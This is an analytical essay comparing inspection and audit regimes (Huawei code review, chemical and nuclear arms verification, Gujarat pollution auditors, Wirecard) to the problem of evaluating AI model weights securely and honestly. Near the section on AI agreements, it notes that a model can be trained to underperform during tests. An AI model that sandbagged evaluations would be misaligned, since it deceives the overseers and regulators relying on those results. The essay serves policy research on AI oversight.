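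In 2024, writers and newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement used similar methods to inspect its training data. OpenAI agreed to show the writers' representatives the data on an offline computer at its San Francisco office. The representatives had to sign confidentiality agreements and a visitors' log, and leave phones and cameras outside.

OpenAI provided The New York Times and other newspapers with two virtual machines, simulated computers running on OpenAI's systems. In November 2024, after the newspapers' experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the data, OpenAI's engineers erased the experts' saved work from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could not use it to show where their articles had gone. The newspapers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a settings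 change the newspapers had requested.

The episode shows why it matters who hosts an inspection, even under a judge's supervision. The newspapers also had to rely on OpenAI to include everything it had trained on. A litigant can question engineers under oath and ask for internal records, and a judge can punish a false answer. But these powers don't prove that the data on the machine is complete, as the Huawei inspectors' experience with partial code suggests.

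### What carries over to AI weights

The owner of secret code or records often has some say over where they are inspected or who inspects them. Huawei approved the building in Banbury, and a litigant can object to an expert. Regulation AT gave trading firms no say over either, and they fought it successfully. Banks have little say, but they accept examiners as a condition of doing business. An AI developer that is free to refuse an evaluation will probably want terms closer to Huawei's.

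People and agencies with authorised access caused most of the leaks in these cases. Stronger security against outsiders would not have stopped Harris, the New York Fed employee or Samsung's lawyers. The arrangements address this risk by vetting and naming the people who get access and restricting what they do afterwards. They also depend on a court or government that can punish either side or shut it out of a market. Arms inspectors sent to a rival state often have no such court or government to rely on.

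AI weights need stronger protection than most of these secrets, because a thief can use them almost immediately:

| Secret | What a thief gains from a copy | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's source code | Weaknesses to exploit and designs to imitate | A rival still has to make the equipment |
| Trading code | A strategy to copy or trade against | Strategies lose value as markets change |
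| Bank supervisors' records | Early knowledge of a bank's problems | The information goes out of date |
| Slot-machine code | Ways to cheat machines in use | The regulator can withdraw the machines |
| AI training data | Material for training a model | Training is expensive |
| AI weights | The finished model | The thief needs computers to run it |

The room would need strict control of cables, ports and drives, because a model with a trillion weights would fit on a drive that a visitor could hide in a pocket. Paper would hardly matter. Printing the weights at 800 numbers a page would take 1.25 billion pages, so limits on printing would work very well.

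An expert can read source code on an offline laptop but would learn almost nothing from reading the numbers in a weight file. An inspection room for weights therefore also needs the GPUs and staff to run the model.

AI models also change often, which makes them harder to inspect. The Huawei centre aimed to examine each relevant product at least once every two years, and its 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations in 2018. An AI inspectorate working at that pace would fall behind new versions, as an annual auditor would. To keep up, it would have to examine fewer models, work faster or stay inside the company, as bank examiners do.

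The AI inspector's job is easier than the Huawei centre's in one respect, because the weights that an evaluator tests can be the same file that customers use, with no build in between. Comparing hashes can therefore be enough, as it is on a casino floor. But the software that runs the model and filters its answers is ordinary code, and to match the running version to its source code, the inspector would need the repeatable builds that Huawei took years to produce.

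## Arms inspections between states that share no trusted host

When an inspector works for a rival state, no court can punish a leak and no regulator can bar the offender from a market. Governments have still agreed to let foreigners inspect sensitive sites, and physicists have spent decades on ways to check nuclear warheads without letting inspectors look inside. In arms control, the "host" is the inspected state, which owns both the building and the secret, like a developer that runs its own model during a test.

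### What a state may hide from chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a "challenge inspection" of a particular site. The convention's own organisation sends the inspectors, and none of them may be a citizen of either state.

Even these neutral inspectors don't see everything. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, they work by "managed access", which means that the host has to let them in but can negotiate over what they see. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the host may:

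- take sensitive papers out of offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computer systems and switch off data displays
- limit the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals are present
- have the inspectors pick a set number or percentage of buildings instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site

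In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it protected has nothing to do with the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not invoke national security to conceal a violation. The inspectors should begin with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, and they may not keep material that proves irrelevant.

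Because the inspectors choose the buildings, the host cannot clean up only the ones they will enter. If one of 20 buildings contains illegal weapons, inspectors who choose five have a 25 percent chance of finding them. If four buildings contain weapons, the chance of finding any rises to 72 percent.

The timetable favours the host. It may learn which site the inspectors want to see only 12 hours before they reach the country, but it can then take up to 108 hours to let them in, five days in total. Once at the site, the inspectors watch the exits, but they may not search people or private cars as they leave. Tonnes of chemicals would be hard to move past them, but model weights are far easier to carry out, so an AI inspection would need much shorter notice or stricter searches. As of 2021 no state had requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well these rules would work against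 a state determined to cheat.

### Why a warhead is harder to check than a factory

Managed access suits a chemical plant because inspectors can usually get the evidence they need without seeing the owner's secrets. For example, the owner can cover a control panel and still let inspectors take samples from the drains. In a warhead, the evidence is the materials and their arrangement, which are also what the owner needs to keep secret.

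Engel and Danagoulian (2019) explain in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* that past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly avoided the problem of verifying warheads by covering missiles and bombers instead. A treaty on the warheads themselves would need a way to catch a state that dismantled a fake and kept the real weapon. But an inspector who opened the weapon would learn its design, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping other states acquire such weapons. Persbo and Bjorningstad conclude that inspectors who cannot open a weapon may be unable to prove their assessment correct, so states must accept some uncertainty.

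An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object and displays only yes or no. In the version Britain and Norway built, a detector records the energies of gamma rays from a sealed container. An electronic unit compares them with the pattern of the declared material, shows a green or red light, and deletes the data.

Both sides have reason to distrust the box. The host fears that the box secretly stores or transmits the measurement. The inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a passing result, which would be easy because the box normally stays on the host's site before use. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston call the host's check "certification" and the inspector's check "authentication". Either check is fairly simple alone, but doing both is difficult because whoever handles the box last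 could have altered it, so each side wants to be last.

One solution is for the two sides to design the box together and make several copies. The host checks them all, and then the inspector picks one at random to use and takes the others home to dismantle. If the host rigs one of ten copies, the inspector has a one in ten chance of using it and will otherwise find it when dismantling the rest. If the host rigs two or more, the inspector is certain to take at least one home. The host keeps the copy that measured the warhead, because its memory might still hold secrets.

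An enclave does a similar job for software, since it processes both sides' secrets and releases only an agreed result. But companies that use enclaves have to trust the chip maker, and two rival states may not have a chip maker they both trust.

### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996 to 2002

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on information barriers for six years. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea describes the aim as letting both countries place plutonium and other weapons material under permanent IAEA monitoring while its form was still classified. American, Russian and IAEA specialists wrote *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001).

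The barrier tested three properties: whether plutonium was present, which isotopes it contained, and its mass. According to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP, inspectors were then to seal and monitor the material, check it again at a conversion plant, and check it once more after the host had converted it, out of their sight, into an unclassified form.

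A weakness of such tests is that the host knows exactly which thresholds a fake has to pass. The partners also never settled how the IAEA could authenticate the instruments. Elections then brought new administrations to power in both countries, and Shea recalls that they decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

### What Britain and Norway learned from a pretend bomb

Britain and Norway began working together in 2007, the first time a state with nuclear weapons and one without had tried to collaborate on this research. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an exercise in June 2009. Norway played a nuclear-armed country dismantling a bomb, and British inspectors followed it through the process. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium.

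The hosts supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and their staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The inspectors handed over their phones and watches and wrote on numbered notepads, which the hosts read before releasing the notes. To keep some control, the inspectors mixed glitter into an adhesive, put it on each seal and photographed the random pattern. They later compared photographs on their own computers, outside the secure area. To swap a seal unnoticed, the hosts would have had to copy the position of every speck.

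The barrier gave the right answer all four times, and the inspectors had high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process. But none of their methods could show that the object had been the declared type of bomb in the first place. The two governments call this the "initialization problem", and it resembles the problem of model identity. Some seals also peeled off the painted walls, vehicles proved almost impossible to seal, and inspectors at times outnumbered the hosts, so some inspectors had the chance to take measurements unsupervised.

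Another exercise, in December 2010, went worse. Norwegians inspected a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where the hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. UK government (2012) slides show that the hosts agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection. But the inspectors received no building plans and could not learn how the bomb's container was made, so they could not judge whether the seals would hold or whether the host could fool the detector. They left without a workable inspection plan.

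The 2009 and 2010 exercises are not strictly comparable, because the 2010 exercise was a short preliminary visit. But Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) sensibly concludes that only agreed and unambiguous procedures protect a process from changes in either side's behaviour. Relations grew friendlier during the 2009 exercise, but inspectors cannot count on that with a rival.

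The team tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and by 2015 it could confirm in a laboratory that a sample was weapons-grade. The team wrote the barrier's software in two programming languages to learn which version would be easier to authenticate. The two governments still called the barrier a research tool and expected it to be challenging to use in a real inspection.

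### A measurement that never records the secret

An information barrier must measure secret information about a warhead before hiding it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid this measurement in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Their method compares an inspected warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Neutrons pass through each object into tubes of gel, where some leave bubbles that a camera can count. Because the tubes contain no electronics, neither side can hide a program in them.

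*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) gives figures for a simulated plutonium sphere that would produce about 1,540 bubbles in a detector. The host wants to keep this number secret. The two sides agree on a total of 10,000 bubbles. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes the detector to neutrons until it contains a "preload" of 10,000 − 1,540 = 8,460 bubbles. The measurement adds about 1,540 more, so the inspector counts about 10,000. A different design that produced 2,500 bubbles would have a preload of 7,500 and give the same total.

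A dishonest host could prepare a different preload to suit a fake. Suppose the fake produces 1,940 bubbles, so the matching preload is 8,060. These are the possible totals:

| Object | Preload for the genuine item (8,460) | Preload for the fake (8,060) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reference (1,540) | 10,000 | 9,600 |
| Fake (1,940) | 10,400 | 10,000 |

The inspector therefore decides at random which detector goes with which object, after the host has prepared both. The random variation in a count of 10,000 is about √10,000, or 100, so an error of 400 stands out. A cheating host escapes detection only if the inspector picks the matching pairs, which has a 50 percent chance. Over five rounds with fresh detectors, the chance of escaping every time falls to 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. Glaser and Goldston are slightly more cautious, giving 95 percent confidence after five rounds.

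The random variation in the totals must not reveal the secret either. If every preload contained exactly 8,460 bubbles, only the warhead's contribution would vary, and totals would typically differ from 10,000 by √1,540, or about 39. With enough readings, an inspector could estimate the warhead's count of 1,540 from that spread. But neutrons also produce the preload, so its count varies too, and the two variances add up to 1,540 + 8,460 = 10,000. The totals therefore vary by about √10,000, or 100, whatever the warhead's count is.

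### What the experiments showed

Two years later, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reported a test of the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes under a metal cover. The test used seven detectors, each with a total of about 1,200 bubbles. An identical pattern gave the expected flat result. The test clearly detected a pattern swapped from left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The evidence was weaker for a pattern in which aluminium replaced one steel cube, since chance alone would produce such a result about 1.3 percent of the time. More bubbles would make such differences easier to detect, because random variation is about 2.9 percent of a count of 1,200 but only 1 percent of a count of 10,000.

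Philippe and colleagues also calculated the chance that a host could escape detection by presenting nine fakes alongside one genuine reference, with a matching preload for each. The reference has a 1 in 10 chance of getting its own preload, in which case the host escapes. If the test also misses 10 percent of mismatches, the total chance of escape is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. They thought the risk of being caught might be enough to deter cheating, and repeated tests would lower the chance of escape.

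The fast neutrons in this experiment distinguish poorly between isotopes, so a host might substitute lower-grade plutonium. Engel and Danagoulian used slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. The host hides the warhead's absorption pattern by adding a metal filter of unknown composition. They tested the method with molybdenum and tungsten in place of two plutonium isotopes, and measurements of about five minutes detected both fakes that contained the wrong mixture. A box that looked identical to the genuine cylinder from one angle looked different when they turned it. However, a bomb's explosives block most slow neutrons, so the host would first have to remove the plutonium core under supervision.

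In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, identified a more basic limit. The inspected items could all match each other and still be empty containers. Inspectors therefore need a reference warhead they believe is real, and they have to keep it in custody between inspections. Engel and Danagoulian suggest getting one by arriving unannounced at a missile base, choosing a weapon at random and moving it under seal with both sides present. The physical measurements would then depend on guards, seals and the right to arrive unannounced.

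Marleau and colleagues also worried that honest mistakes could reveal information about the object. If the object sits slightly out of line, its edges appear in the totals. If the neutron source fails completely, the inspector sees the bare preload of 8,460 and can subtract it from 10,000. Glaser and Goldston suggested photographing the detectors and leaving the film undeveloped while the host checks the detectors in private. If the host then agrees to release the detectors, they can be compared with the photographs. This prevents the host from swapping the detectors, but the host could still hide a failed test by refusing to release them.

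Princeton University (2016) listed the remaining problems as confirming the reference warhead, safeguarding the preloads, and using the method safely on real weapons. Later research has partly addressed these. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, the inspector makes detectors with optical patterns that are hard to copy, and the host destroys a random few to check them. But the 2023 paper *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* says that nobody has yet fully worked out an optimal protocol. In practice, custody and technical proof depend on each other. After their exercises, the UK government and its Norwegian partners concluded that inspectors couldn't maintain a chain of custody without measurements and seals.

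### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Two governments that agreed to limit dangerous AI would each want to test the other's models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes doing this in enclaves that run only code both sides have approved. The inspectors would also check that the weights and code in the test match those used in training or deployment. The paper predicted that minimal versions would be available soon, but it also warned that existing chips might not be secure. The forged enclave reports of the past two years show that this warning was justified.

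Where the technology isn't ready, the proposal would often use physical access instead. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Without seeing any code, they could also limit what the chips can do. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's text answers but not the much larger amounts of data that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together. As in the warhead work, inspectors would rely on a measurement that reveals little about the secret.

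The proposal also considers letting inspectors repeat part of a country's declared computing work in a data centre that both sides trust, but calls this "a tall order". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that a trusted third party would be ideal, but that one acceptable to all the major powers would be extremely hard to find. It instead proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys. All parties could examine the open-source design and monitor the supply chain, much as Britain and Norway designed their barrier together.

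Random selection could help here as well. If a country has rigged 10 of 100 such devices and inspectors take apart 20 at random, the chance that the sample includes none of the rigged ones is about 9.5 percent. But sampling only catches rigged devices if the inspectors can recognise the change, which is much harder in a modern chip than in a box of standard electronic parts. They could also miss a flaw that both sides overlooked in the shared design.

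AI inspectors would have a big advantage over warhead inspectors because they can compare two sets of weights exactly by their hashes, without guarding a reference object or worrying about random variation. But matching hashes would not show that the country had submitted its strongest model, just as two matching containers could both be empty. A model, unlike a warhead, can also behave differently during a test, because a developer can train it to underperform. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes making evaluations robust to this as a very difficult open problem.

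In a version dated November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* said that governments could start physical inspections immediately. It estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of the sealed device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods it proposed needed years of research.

The same proposal suggests that effective verification could help bring about an AI agreement, as it has with past agreements. The warhead research gives only limited support for this, because the Trilateral Initiative made substantial technical progress and the governments still abandoned it. The research gives better support for starting work on verification early, because the Initiative's six years of political backing were not long enough to settle how inspectors could authenticate their instruments.

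## What keeps an auditor or host honest

AI auditors may well want to please the developer, which grants their access and sometimes pays for their work, whereas inspectors from a rival state have no wish to please the country they inspect. A neutral host would face the same temptation as an auditor if developers could choose it.

### Competence, independence and integrity

An auditor or host needs competence, independence and integrity. Competence is the skill and care to do the work properly. Independence is freedom from anyone who gains from a particular result. Integrity is the willingness to tell the truth and keep promises, even when the auditor or host would benefit from cheating.

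An auditor can fall short on competence, independence or honesty while meeting the other two. AISI had no commercial stake in its July 2026 hacking tests and was open about its mistakes, but some of them were serious. The inspectors of Huawei's code were skilled and reported serious flaws, but Huawei employed them. Ronald Harris was a capable programmer and did not work for a casino, but he rigged slot machines in Nevada.

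Most auditing reforms try to make auditors independent, usually by changing who chooses and pays them. There is good evidence that this can make ordinary auditors more truthful, though it would not have stopped Harris or prevented AISI's mistakes.

### A trial with factory auditors in Gujarat

The evidence comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, which has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. The rules looked strict because audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

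Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all thought the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

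The researchers and the state regulator ran a two-year experiment at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 plants at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had drawn at random.
- **Central payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
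- **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

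Near the end, the colleges also made repeat checks at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The results for soot and dust from boilers show how the auditors had been cheating. These are the shares of readings that fell just below the legal limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it:

| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

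Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were above the limit, while repeat checks found that 59 percent were. The auditors seem to have written down numbers low enough to pass but high enough to look real.

Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in old-system auditors' reports than in the repeat checks. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put far too many soot readings just below the limit.

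About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Truthful audits probably changed behaviour mainly at the dirtiest plants because those plants were the most likely to face a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant's pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

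The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think these readings were genuine, such as other high readings at the same plants.

### Which part of the reform worked

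The trial measured the effect of the whole package, not of each part, because every plant in the new system received all of it. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come from choosing better firms or simply from making auditors richer.

The study also gives weaker evidence about two of the parts. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported at new-system plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed that season could explain the rise. Auditors who had recently faced a repeat check also became more accurate at old-system plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too.

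Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants still choose their auditors, those known for leniency will still win business, whatever the repeat checks find. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can collect a higher fee and invent them as before. And an auditor assigned at random cannot do the work properly if the fee doesn't cover its cost.

Gujarat adopted much of the package. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, says that software has assigned auditors at random across the state since 2015 and that plants pay a fixed price. The new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

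In an AI version, developers could pay set fees into a fund, an outside body could pick the evaluator, and another evaluator could rerun some of the tests on the same version of the model. Checks would need to be more frequent than in Gujarat. If each audit has an independent 20 percent chance of a repeat check, an auditor who falsifies ten audits has an 89 percent chance that at least one of them will be rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while an AI evaluator that falsifies two has only a 36 percent chance.

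### How Wirecard's auditor trusted the wrong evidence

The repeat checks in Gujarat worked because the checkers measured the chimney gases themselves. The auditor of Wirecard, a German payments company, accepted letters for years about money it had not traced to a bank. Wirecard was worth €24.6 billion when it joined Germany's leading share index in September 2018, according to Fortune (2020).

Wirecard said trustees in Asia held large sums for it in escrow accounts, as security for its business partners. From 2016 to 2018 its auditor, EY, did not ask OCBC Bank in Singapore whether the money was there. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard itself, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. A senior auditor at another firm said that confirming bank balances independently is something trainees learn on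 their first day.

A director of the trustee company, Citadelle, issued 13 false confirmation letters between March 2016 and April 2018. The charges concerned nearly €1.1 billion, and in January 2026 a Singapore court sentenced him to ten years in prison, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted and Sentenced for Falsification of Accounts* (2026). The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that he almost exposed the fraud by accident in March 2016, but then assured EY that he held the cash.

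EY also had confirmations from Wirecard's business partners, but extra confirmations help only to the extent that they are independent of each other. If three honest sources each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 percent, but if one fraudster controls all three, they are wrong together. Prosecutors in Singapore said that a middleman had connected Wirecard's managers with the trustee and told the trustee to sign false letters, according to Singapore Law Watch's *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard*.

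Another accounting firm, KPMG, began a special investigation in October 2019. It could match €85 million of partners' payments to statements from Wirecard's own bank. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) found only the trustee's confirmations for another €1 billion or so, supposedly paid into the trust accounts. The trustee had ended the relationship and no longer answered Wirecard's inquiries. KPMG received no evidence that anyone had assessed the trustee's reliability before appointing it. KPMG also saw letters from two banks about balances at the end of 2019, but would not vouch for them until the banks' own neutral offices had confirmed them directly.

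The direct check came in June 2020, when the two Philippine banks that by then supposedly held the money told EY that the account numbers did not match any accounts. One bank called the certificate it had supposedly issued "bogus", according to the Inquirer's *BPI, BDO*. Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist and filed for insolvency. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there, Fortune (2020) reported. A reliable answer from OCBC in 2016 could therefore have exposed the fraud four years earlier.

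EY says the fraudsters deceived it, and it has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws. Those laws might explain why OCBC would not have answered, but the trustee's letter was still not good evidence. EY could have withheld approval of the accounts until the trustee consented to a direct check. If the trustee had refused, that would have been a warning sign.

Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the audit firm €500,000, about 0.03 percent of the missing money, and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of companies important to the public, subject to appeal. The law barred the body from naming the firm, but Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* identifies it as EY.

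The trustee failed on integrity, while the regulator faulted EY for its professional work. The trustee director's brother, who ran another company, was jailed for four weeks for failing to use reasonable diligence when he signed letters to Wirecard, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024). The recipient of such a letter cannot tell whether the signatory is lying or careless.

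A trusted host that vouched for a model's score would be in the same position as the trustee. To check the score directly, the auditor would itself have to hash the weights on the host's machines or rerun some of the questions on a copy of the model whose origin it had verified.

### Independence rules proposed for AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several rules to keep AI auditors independent. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

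Several of the paper's authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate AI models and would gain business if audits became standard. This makes their case for more audits less persuasive than their support for rules that would restrict their own work.

The experience in Gujarat suggests that disclosure alone probably does little. Everyone there knew that plants paid their auditors, and most of the false reports still went through. Disclosure helps when readers can discount a compromised report or demand another one, as an insurer might before covering a developer. It is less useful to a regulator that must accept any certified auditor.

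Cooling-off periods address the risk that an auditor who hopes to join a developer next year will go easy on it now, or that an engineer who has just left a developer will end up judging their own work. Gujarat limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant, also to prevent close relationships, but the plant could still choose another lenient firm.

The trial most strongly supports taking both the payment and the selection of auditors away from the audited company at the same time. This would be a large change, because in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. AVERI already refuses cash from frontier AI companies, but its donors cannot pay for every audit, and a developer can still decide whether to give it access.

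### Whether an overseer improves audits

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A 2002 law created the PCAOB to investigate and fine auditors and to decide who may audit public companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

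PCAOB oversight seems to have made company accounts more credible to investors. It began at different times for different companies, depending on their auditors and the ends of their financial years. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) used these differences in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* and found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once oversight had begun, which suggests that they trusted the numbers more. This is good evidence of what investors believed, but they could have overestimated how much the audits had improved.

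The PCAOB's inspection findings also seem to matter to investors. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* reports that companies selling additional shares had to offer a larger discount if the PCAOB had found their auditor deficient. The result concerns smaller auditors, which the PCAOB inspects every three years. It is a correlation, and part of it could arise because riskier companies choose weaker auditors.

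Neither study could compare each report with an independent measurement of the truth, as the researchers in Gujarat did, so the evidence that oversight improves audits is positive but indirect. The PCAOB also left companies paying their own auditors, so its record provides little evidence about central payment. An overseer can also act too late, as Germany's did when it punished Wirecard's auditor almost three years after the company collapsed.

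### A small pool of experts

These reforms all need enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it could use. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier AI model for dangerous abilities. If only five could, and three had recent contracts with the developer, a strict independence rule would leave two, and the developer could correctly guess which one would be randomly assigned half the time.

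Cooling-off periods shrink the pool further. If 15 of every 100 specialists changed sides each year, a two-year period would restrict the work of about 30 at any time. An overseer would need to hire from the same pool, and its inspectors might later want jobs at the firms they inspect.

Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors at several levels and for particular specialities, so that a firm could qualify to audit a company's security without being able to test for biological risks. Firms could also form consortia. This would help new auditors enter the market, but a body under pressure to accredit more of them could easily lower its standards.

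Frequent rotation also wastes expertise, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where rotation would waste a lot of expertise, as in financial auditing. They note that a market with few auditors could reward a reputation for accuracy more strongly, but that recent American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without regulation. For AI, a fixed term of two or three years that the developer could neither shorten nor renew seems a reasonable compromise.

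### Honest reports and safe custody

Reporting scores honestly and keeping a developer's weights secure are separate problems, and an auditor or host can succeed at one while failing at the other. The Gujarat reforms addressed only honest reporting, since the waste water samples that auditors handled did not need protection from theft.

A repeat check can catch a false pollution reading because the plant is still there to measure, but rerunning a model's tests won't reveal that an evaluator secretly copied its weights, because copying them doesn't change the model's answers.

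| Reform | Effect on honest reporting | Effect on custody of weights and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Stops developers from choosing a lenient auditor | Gives more organisations access over time |
| Central payment | Removes the reward for pleasing the developer | None, unless the fee also pays for security |
| Repeat checks | Expose false results | Add another party with access and don't detect copying |
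| Cooling-off periods | Reduce favours to future employers | Slow the movement of secrets to rivals |
| Overseer | Can remove dishonest auditors | Helps only if it also inspects security |

Random assignment can expose a developer's models to substantially more evaluators. If a developer releases six models in a year and draws one of five evaluators at random for each, an average of 3.7 different evaluators will have had access by the end of the year (5 × (1 − 0.8⁶)), compared with one under a long-term contract. A single well-guarded host could limit this exposure by letting evaluators run tests without holding the weights, but everyone would then depend on that host.

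An overseer could check how well a host protects what it holds by reading access logs and hiring people to try to break in. The results would be harder to interpret than a repeat pollution reading. A successful break-in would prove that the host was weak, but even if the hired attackers failed, a foreign intelligence service might succeed because it could have more skill and far more time.

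## Whether institutions can replace attestation, guarantee by guarantee

A developer and an institute could do without attestation by sending the weights and the questions to a trusted host. For the host to be a full substitute, four premises must be true:

1. A body exists that both sides trust.
2. That body can secure the weights.
3. Somebody can check its conduct, or punish it for misconduct.
4. Outsiders who rely on the result trust it too.

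### Whether a trusted host could replace attestation

Nearly everyone able to run a frontier model has a stake in the outcome, so it is hard to find a host that both sides trust. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, for example, and governments both buy models and restrict them. But a host with a stake can still be suitable if it has little reason to commit the breach that each side fears. A developer that sells its model through a cloud platform already relies on that platform to protect its weights. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) makes a similar point about multi-party computation, which is that parties who all trust one cloud provider can skip the cryptography and combine their data in a closed environment called a "clean room". Companies and institutes in one country often do trust the same provider.

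A host is a security risk because it creates another copy of the weights for spies to steal, but the developer's own premises are not perfectly safe either. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies. An enclave outside the developer's premises also holds a copy, though a thief has to break the enclave to use it. A host that matches the developer's security is therefore an acceptable substitute for most models, but a new host would struggle to meet that standard.

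The host's conduct is harder to check, because copying a file leaves no mark on it. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes the same difficulty in European data-sharing schemes, which rely largely on policies and contracts, and compliance with these is difficult and costly to verify. An institute can look for signs that its questions leaked by comparing a later model's scores on them with its scores on a holdout set, as SecureBio does. Each holdout set can be used for only one such check. No similar check exists for copied weights, so the developer has to rely on vetting, searches and the host's fear of punishment.

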